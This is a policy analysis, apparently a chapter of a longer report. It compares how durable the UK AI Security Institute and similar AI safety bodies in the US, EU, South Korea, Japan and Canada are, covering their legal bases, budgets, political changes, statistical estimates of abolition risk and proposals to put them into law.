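The UK AI Security Institute has about as little legal protection as the US center. No act of Parliament created it, and it can test unreleased models only if AI companies agree. Yet by late 2026 it had outlasted two prime ministers and the department that housed it, and its budget was growing. Among similar bodies elsewhere, the European Union's AI Office has the strongest legal basis, although the law does more to protect the office's work than to keep the office in existence.

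### Three prime ministers and four names

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million. The body became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. Labour kept it after winning the election of July 2024.

In February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

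New ministers have tended to endanger British agencies more than new governing parties have. Kyle was the second technology secretary to oversee the institute, and Liz Kendall became the third in September 2025. Renaming the institute let Kyle put his mark on it without closing it. Howard Lutnick did the same with the American institute four months later.

Andy Burnham, who replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, broke up the institute's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Sunak had created three years earlier. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, reports that experts were divided over Burnham's changes to technology policy. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the rest of the government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Computer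 Weekly reports that a minister told Parliament the institute would sit in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That brought it closer to the prime minister than it had been in DSIT. It kept its name and functions, so the move was not a termination by Lewis's definition.

Other bodies in DSIT fared worse than the AI institute. DSIT's annual report for 2025–26 says the department was absorbing the UK Space Agency, an executive agency since 2011, from April 1, 2026, having already absorbed Building Digital UK, which extends broadband networks. Less than four months after that date, DSIT was being dismantled. Turning the AI institute into an executive agency would therefore give it little security.

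The Cabinet Office may not be a permanent home either. The announcement that gave it the AI institute also moved four of its other units, including the one that screens foreign investments for security risks, to different departments. A later prime minister who cares less about AI could move the institute just as quickly.

### How much larger its budget is

Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times as much money as the American center, while the Associated Press story published by ABC News implies about eight times as much. Most of the difference between these ratios comes from whether they count the American center's loan, which raises its total for the year from $10 million to about $15 million. Both ratios imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million a year.

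The British institute's official budget in the government's 2025 Spending Review is £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. That review set day-to-day budgets for three years and investment budgets for four, so the institute gets £60 million to £80 million a year, depending on how its money divides between them. This is about $80 million to $107 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million. The British institute's planned budget was therefore about 8 to 11 times the US appropriation, or 5 to 7 times the total with the loan.

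The gap has probably grown since. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £120 million for the institute on top of the £240 million from the Spending Review. The Treasury did not say how many years the new money would cover. If the institute spends it over the same period as the £240 million, its budget will average £90 million to £120 million a year, or 12 to 16 times the American appropriation.

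A budget planned several years ahead makes it easier to hire people and buy computing power. The plan doesn't guarantee the money, because Parliament votes on departments' funding every year and a new chancellor can change the figures. But under a government that can pass its own budget, the institute is unlikely to lose money by accident the way CISA did in 2026.

Staff could be harder to keep than money. Transformer reports that the institute has more than three times as many people as the US center. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing leading technical specialists into government for less than companies would pay them. A hiring freeze or a dull new assignment might therefore be enough to make many of them leave.

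### Security agencies, the prime minister and the companies

The institute has close ties to Britain's security agencies. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. In *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute criticized the British institute's partnership with the defense ministry's science laboratory as a turn toward military and security uses of AI. Narayan also described the institute as working with the national security community in a written answer to Parliament in March 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*. By October, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the institute was planning with the National Cyber Security Centre, a part of GCHQ, how the government should respond to incidents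 caused by AI agents.

These agencies could become valuable defenders of the institute, since they are permanent, have the support of both main parties, and use its expertise. CISA's experience suggests that a security mission mainly protects work that those in power regard as security. Britain's AI Security Institute has so far kept a fairly broad program. Its home page features a study, published in *Science*, of how AI models persuade people, next to one on the hacking abilities of models that anyone can download. The persuasion research would be easier to drop than the hacking tests if a minister wanted a narrower institute.

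Its leaders have also advised prime ministers from both main parties. By November 2026 the institute's two directors were Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's adviser on AI, and Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who helped establish the institute, had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser under Starmer and then Burnham. Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

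Burnham has since relied publicly on the institute. On November 30 he had it publish a briefing on the growing risks of AI, the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and the institute is drafting safety standards for G20 members to discuss, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) from the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham would find it awkward to cut the institute before then. His successor may not support it, though, and British prime ministers of the past decade lasted only about two years on average.

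The companies have their own reasons to cooperate, because they get expert testing without paying for it and can fix problems before release. According to DSIT's report, the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have listed several vulnerabilities the institute found in their recent models.

But the institute cannot compel companies to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its early access to models has been under threat. In October the Cabinet Office announced that the institute was testing the latest models, and said this followed work with the developers "and the US Government". If American officials can influence which models the institute receives, they could weaken it without anyone in Britain deciding to.

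### Proposals to put the institute into law

Labour once planned to move the institute further from ministers' daily control. eWeek reports that Kyle's proposed AI bill would have made it an "arm's length government body". Two years after Labour took office, the institute was still part of a department.

By 2025 ministers showed little interest in giving the AI Security Institute powers. When asked that July whether it would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI systems. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October whether it would get binding regulatory functions, Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered by describing its commitment to scientific research.

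The most ambitious AI bill of 2026, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, would prohibit anyone from developing superintelligent AI and create powers to monitor and control such systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill of that name in September. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government would not support the bill but was considering narrower measures on national security risks.

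A more likely route is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government has promised to pass. It would make essential services report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would look at using the bill and the rules around it to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. They did not propose a statute for the institute, but a reporting system would need someone able to analyze the reports, and the institute is an obvious candidate.

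### Four bodies with different foundations

The EU, South Korea, Japan and Canada founded their AI bodies in 2024. They differ in what the law requires of them and in whether they have been through a change of government.

| Body | Legal basis | Host | Money | Change of government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers' decision | Cabinet Office | £240 million from the 2025 review, plus £120 million | Conservative to Labour, then a new Labour prime minister |
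| EU AI Office | Commission decision, then the AI Act | European Commission | EU budget, planned to 2027 | New Commission under the same president |
| South Korea's institute | Government decision, then the AI Basic Act | A state-funded research institute | State budget, voted yearly | Conservative to Democratic president |
| Japan's institute | Government decision | A public technology agency | State budget, voted yearly | Two new prime ministers from the same party |
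| Canada's institute | Government decision | Federal industry department | C$50 million over five years | New prime minister from the same party |

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, months before the AI Act became law. The office is part of the Commission's department for digital policy. Under the act, the Commission alone is responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and must entrust this work to the AI Office. The office can demand documents and test a model, and the Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

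South Korea's institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute. The AI Basic Act, which lawmakers from both main parties supported that December, came into force in January 2026. It lists the institute's tasks, such as analyzing risks and developing ways to evaluate AI. However, it only permits the science minister to operate such an institute and the government to fund it, so closing the institute or ending its funding would probably not break the law. The institute survived the change from Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative president, to Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party in June 2025.

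Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry. Japan's 2025 AI law set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister but did not establish the institute. The institute has worked under three prime ministers, all from the Liberal Democratic Party, so it has not yet faced a government led by another party.

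Canada's institute, launched in November 2024, has the clearest financial deadline. Its C$50 million covers five years from the 2024–25 budget year, so a government that wanted to end it could let the money run out in 2029. The governing party did not change when Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau as prime minister in March 2025, since both are Liberals.

Of these five bodies, only the British and South Korean ones have been through a change of government from one party to its main rival. Both survived, and Britain's had no statute at the time. Two cases over such a short period can't show that a statute is unnecessary, especially since both incoming governments were interested in AI.

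### What a legal duty adds

A duty written into law gives people grounds to object when an agency stops working. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's defenders could use such duties in court more easily than USAID's defenders could. If British ministers told the AI Security Institute to stop testing models, they would probably not be breaking any law.

The protection a legal duty gives depends on its wording. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to supervise general-purpose models, but it allows the AI Office to decide whether to test a particular one. A hostile Commission could keep the office open to process paperwork and let its technical team shrink. The act also leaves the Commission free to organize its own departments, so it could probably split up the office or merge it with another as long as someone continued the work. EU governments or the European Parliament could sue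 the Commission for failing to act, but a research group or a citizen would find that very difficult.

Duties placed on companies may protect an agency more than duties placed on the agency itself. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold for "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of those models must also report serious incidents. The notices arrive whether or not the Commission's leaders want them, and companies that have paid to comply will want someone competent to read them. The Congressional Budget Office had similar protection in 1995.

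Governments can still postpone or weaken such duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. South Korea's government promised not to fine companies under its new law for at least a year. Both moves eased the demands on companies but left the body in charge with its legal role. The European proposal would also give the AI Office more work, supervising many systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. But an agency whose rules are suspended for long enough will have less to do and a weaker case for its budget.

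An institute that relies on voluntary cooperation can keep working when legislation fails. Canada's main AI bill died in January 2025, when Trudeau suspended Parliament, but the country's AI safety institute, then two months old, carried on because none of its work depended on the bill. If the government had waited for a statute before founding the institute, Canada might still not have one.

The strength of a legal duty also depends on how hard it is to repeal. The AI Act can be changed only if the Commission proposes an amendment and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments agree to it. Repeal is easier in Britain, so a statute for the AI Security Institute would mainly delay abolition, as one did for NHS England, and specialists with offers from AI companies might leave before the vote.

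## Estimating how long AI institutes will last

A statute would mainly delay any move to abolish the British institute. For the US center, a rough calculation from Lewis's coefficients suggests that the risk of abolition more than tripled when Trump returned to office, and that a statute would have cut that risk by about half. But Lewis studied agencies quite unlike an AI testing center, and his figures cover only abolition.

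### The center's risk in 2025 and 2026

The calculation compares later years with 2024, the center's first full year. The president then was Biden, whose administration had founded the center, and Republicans held the House, so government was divided. In 2025 and 2026, the center faced a president from the other party (a coefficient of 0.52) and a unified government (0.67). Together they give this hazard ratio:

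exp(0.52 + 0.67) = exp(1.19) ≈ 3.3

The center's hazard in each of those years was therefore about 3.3 times its 2024 level. The 95 percent range is roughly 2.1 to 5.2, if the errors in the two coefficients are independent. A statute (coefficient −0.73) would have cut the hazard by 52 percent in any year.

Converting these ratios into yearly risks requires a starting rate. The yearly records in Lewis's model contain 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years, an average of 3.9 percent a year. The table uses that average as the center's risk in 2024.

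| Year | Sum of coefficients | Multiple of 2024 risk | Yearly risk without a statute | Yearly risk with a statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0 | 1 | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 2025 and 2026 | 1.19 | 3.3 | 12.7% | 6.1% |
| 2027, if a Democratic House counts as unfriendly | 0.78 | 2.2 | 8.5% | 4.1% |
| 2027, if it does not | 0.52 | 1.7 | 6.5% | 3.1% |

By these figures, the center had about a 24 percent chance of ending during 2025 and 2026, or 12 percent with a statute. It was still open in early December 2026, but this is weak evidence for or against the estimate, because an agency with a risk of only 3.9 percent a year would also probably have survived both years, with a 92 percent chance.

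The starting rate is only an illustration. The average already includes many years under unfriendly presidents, so an agency under a friendly president should start nearer 3 percent. It also includes agencies with statutes, so an agency without one should start higher. Kuipers and colleagues found that the risk for independent agencies more than tripled once they were three years old, an age the center reached in the fall of 2026.

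The multiplier of 3.3 also leaves out two other terms in the model that changed in 2025. Agencies faced a higher risk under Republican presidents, whoever had founded them (coefficient 0.38), and in the first year of a new administration (coefficient 0.22). With both included, the multiplier is about 6 for 2025 and 4.8 for 2026, when the administration was no longer new. This raises the chance of the center ending in those two years from 24 to about 37 percent.

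### What changes in January 2027

When Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, government will be divided again and the 0.67 will no longer apply. Trump will still count as unfriendly, but it is hard to decide how to count the House.

Lewis coded a House majority as unfriendly if a different party had held the House when the agency began. Republicans held the House when the center began in the fall of 2023, so the Democratic House of 2027 counts as unfriendly under his rule, even though a Democratic administration founded the center. That adds 0.26 to the sum.

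The rule makes sense for an agency that the House voted to create, but the House never voted on the center. Its majority in 2023 is therefore weak evidence of who wanted the center to exist, so the lower estimate for 2027 is better. The 0.26 is also imprecise, with a standard error of 0.17. The model also has a separate term for a Republican House (0.31, even less precise), which would disappear at the same time and more than cancel the increase.

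The center's chance of ending in 2027 or 2028 is 16 percent under one coding and 13 percent under the other. With a statute, the chances would be 8 and 6 percent.

A friendly president in 2029 would not necessarily make the center safe. If the president's party also controlled Congress, the model's term for unified government would apply again, nearly doubling the estimated risk compared with divided government. This is plausible because a party that controls both branches can reorganize even the agencies it likes.

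### Why the estimate is weak

The result changes little across Lewis's party-based models. The multiplier is 3.1 in his model for agencies with known budgets and 3.3 in his model that excludes temporary agencies. The estimated effect of a statute varies more, with the hazard falling to between 39% and 52% of its original level. A larger problem is that these models may not apply to an AI institute.

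Lewis excluded research bodies and offices too small to be listed in the *Government Manual*. For example, he included the Office of Economic Opportunity, a major part of Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, but left out Learn and Serve America, a program run by the agency now called AmeriCorps. The center is a small unit inside a laboratory inside a department, so it looks more like Learn and Serve America.

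Lewis's data also end in 1997, long before the Trump administration closed USAID while its statute was still in force. A statute may protect an agency less now than it did then, and even then it may have protected agencies less than the coefficient suggests. The model assumes that every agency will end eventually, so Lewis tested how the estimates would change if the surviving agencies lasted another 10, 30, 50 or 100 years. The estimated effects of fixed features, such as a founding statute, shrank but remained statistically significant.

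In the model, whether a president is friendly to the center depends only on party, which may be wrong in this case. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group, said the center was kept in June 2025 because it had support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. If Trump counts as friendly because his commerce secretary gave the center a new name and mission, the multiplier for 2025 and 2026 falls from 3.3 to about 2.

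Finally, Lewis counts a body that is renamed but stays in place as a survivor. He did not count the Social Security Administration as a new agency when it left its department in 1994 and took on new responsibilities, because it kept its name. Under his rules, nothing that happened to the US center in 2025 or 2026 counts as a termination, so the model cannot reflect the order to stop publishing reports, the missing director or the pause in hiring. If Congress moved the testers into a powerful new regulator with a different name, that would count as a termination.

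### Four institutes compared

No comparable calculation exists for the other institutes. Lewis studied only American agencies, and Greasley and Hanretty's British study left out units inside departments, like the UK institute. The table instead compares four bodies on the features that mattered in the earlier cases.

| | US center | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office | South Korea's institute |
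|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | None, though a House committee has approved one | None | AI Act assigns it work, but a Commission decision created it | AI Basic Act permits it but does not require it |
| Budget | Up to $10 million for 2026, plus a loan | £240 million over several years, plus £120 million | EU budget, planned to 2027 | State budget, voted yearly |
| Main clients | White House, security officials, AI developers | Prime minister, security agencies, AI developers | European Commission, companies that must comply | Science ministry |
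| Founding coalition | Democratic administration; a Republican one kept it | Conservative government; Labour kept it | Commission, then EU governments and Parliament | Conservative government; both main parties backed the later law |
| Mission | Security tests, standards, competition with China | Security, with some wider research | Enforcing rules on general-purpose models | Analyzing risks and developing tests |
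| Legal duties | None | None | Commission must supervise models; developers must report to it | Law lists tasks but does not compel them |

None of the four looks likely to be abolished in the next two years. The risk that the US center is simply closed is probably below the 13 percent estimate for 2027 and 2028, because the administration has its own uses for the center. The greater risk is that another body replaces it. The UK institute seems safe at least through Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The EU's office is the safest of the four because of the Commission's legal duties. South Korea's institute depends more on bipartisan support than on its law.

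Hollowing out is a much greater risk, and at the US center it has already begun. The center has lost its director and, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, it has also lost Paul Christiano, its best-known AI safety researcher. A Democratic Congress could increase the center's budget but could not make the administration hire people or publish reports unless a law required it. The UK institute has the money to avoid this for now, though it could still lose specialists or access to models. Officials in Brussels and Seoul could let the technical work shrink without breaking the law.

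The institutes never had much formal independence, since all of them answer to the governments or officials they advise. The US center has lost the most independence in practice, because of the publishing pause. The UK institute gave up some independence for influence when it moved closer to the prime minister. This works well as long as the prime minister wants to hear about risks, but nothing would stop a later one from keeping unwelcome findings private. The EU's office is the most secure of the four because a published law limits what it can demand and specifies companies' obligations to it. But it is still part of the Commission, which also wants European AI companies to grow.

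### Proposals to make an AI institute last

Most American proposals begin with a statute. Jay Obernolte's plan to put the center into law follows recommendations from a bipartisan House task force he helped lead, according to MeriTalk. Transformer suggests the added stability might also help the center attract talented staff.

In December 2024, Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and three other senators proposed a more prominent body. Their Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by an undersecretary whom the White House would nominate (MeriTalk). An undersecretary can speak for an agency in disputes among presidential advisers, which the center's director could not do effectively in 2026. But a post that needs Senate confirmation can stay empty for a long time, as the one at CISA did.

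The drafts also show how easily lawmakers can give an office duties without the means to carry them out. Besides authorizing $100 million a year, the Great American AI Act established the center in a separate section and let it charge fees and pay experts more than the normal federal scale. The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, did not mention the center. It gave most of the work to a new undersecretary for AI security, whose office had only one line in the bill's definitions as its legal basis. The bill gave that office no money, no special hiring power and only a narrow right to charge fees.

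That undersecretary would have held the act's rulemaking authority, according to a summary from Trahan's office, and would have had 180 days to write three sets of rules. The LessWrong essay predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". Such an office would start with the problem the Office of Technology Assessment ended up with, a legal mandate without funding. Trahan has since revised the bill.

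Lewis suggested in a footnote that if agencies are easy to end, founders may get more protection from detailed statutes, required procedures and budget devices than from an agency's structure. The AI proposals contain versions of all three. A detailed statute could require the center to test certain models and publish the results. A required procedure could make a company wait for those results before releasing a model. Fees could pay for part of the center's work, making it less dependent on a yearly budget vote.

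The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes relying less on government testers. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, have weakened independent agencies just as AI needs neutral oversight. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign auditors to companies, so that developers could not choose their own. If a later administration neglected the clearinghouse, the auditors would still have their staff and skills. However, the fees would be optional, so companies that disliked the results could stop paying.

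The Institute for Security and Technology is more doubtful about relying on private auditors, because that industry would have to start almost from nothing. It argues that government testing might be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers to check. But a hostile president could control government testers more easily, so the choice depends partly on whether an institute's founders worry more about the companies or about a future administration.

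Under the SAFE AI Act, state law could serve as a different kind of backup. The bill's sponsors call its rules a minimum that states can exceed (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If a later administration removed the federal center's staff, state requirements would still apply to the companies. States would have to find their own testers, but a president could not dismiss those testers.

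### The case against a durable institute

A body that hostile politicians cannot easily change is also hard to fix when it is wrong, as Truman found with independent commissions. Kaufman warned in the 1970s that if agencies never died, "a population of immortals would gradually attain immense proportions". Being hard to fix is a bigger problem for an AI institute, because the systems it tests can change a great deal in the time it takes Congress to amend a law.

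The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how this could happen. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and the undersecretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. The rule against lowering it would protect smaller companies from an overreaching regulator, but if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the office could not cover them until Congress passed another law.

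Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, says the bill is "built to adapt as the technology changes". Giving officials discretion makes adaptation easier. For example, if the law lets the center choose its tests, its leaders can drop outdated ones. But hostile leaders could use the same discretion to drop every test, and the closure of USAID suggests that officials who want an agency to do less will use whatever discretion its statute leaves them.

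As a compromise, Congress could legally require the center to test every model above a threshold, publish at least a summary and report any test it failed to finish, while letting its scientists decide what to test for. Congress could also schedule regular reviews, but it should not give the center an automatic expiry date. Temporary agencies faced a much higher risk of being terminated in Lewis's data, and an expiry date would let opponents close the center just by not renewing it.

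A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would postpone the choice of a permanent structure for federal AI oversight. It would start with a testing program in the Energy Department and require a detailed recommendation for oversight within 360 days, according to *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* by MIRI, a research group that warns about superintelligent AI. The recommendation could propose licensing, "adaptive governance" or a new agency. Congress would know more when it chose that structure, but the program would have to survive until then, and Congress could ignore the recommendation.

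The objection matters less for a body with little power. If a center that can only test and advise makes a mistake, a company or another agency can disregard it. A regulator that can block a model or limit how fast AI abilities grow could do much more harm by being wrong, so its founders have more reason to make its rules easy to revise. The White House made a similar distinction in its AI policy framework. It told Congress to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" (quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*) but did not object to testing by existing agencies.

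An institute that is allowed to lapse may also be hard to rebuild quickly when it is needed. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that AI legislation may stall for long periods and then move suddenly after a frightening incident. After such an incident, Congress could quickly enlarge a small center that still had its experts and its agreements with developers. If the center had closed, the government would have to recruit experts and negotiate access to models during the emergency.
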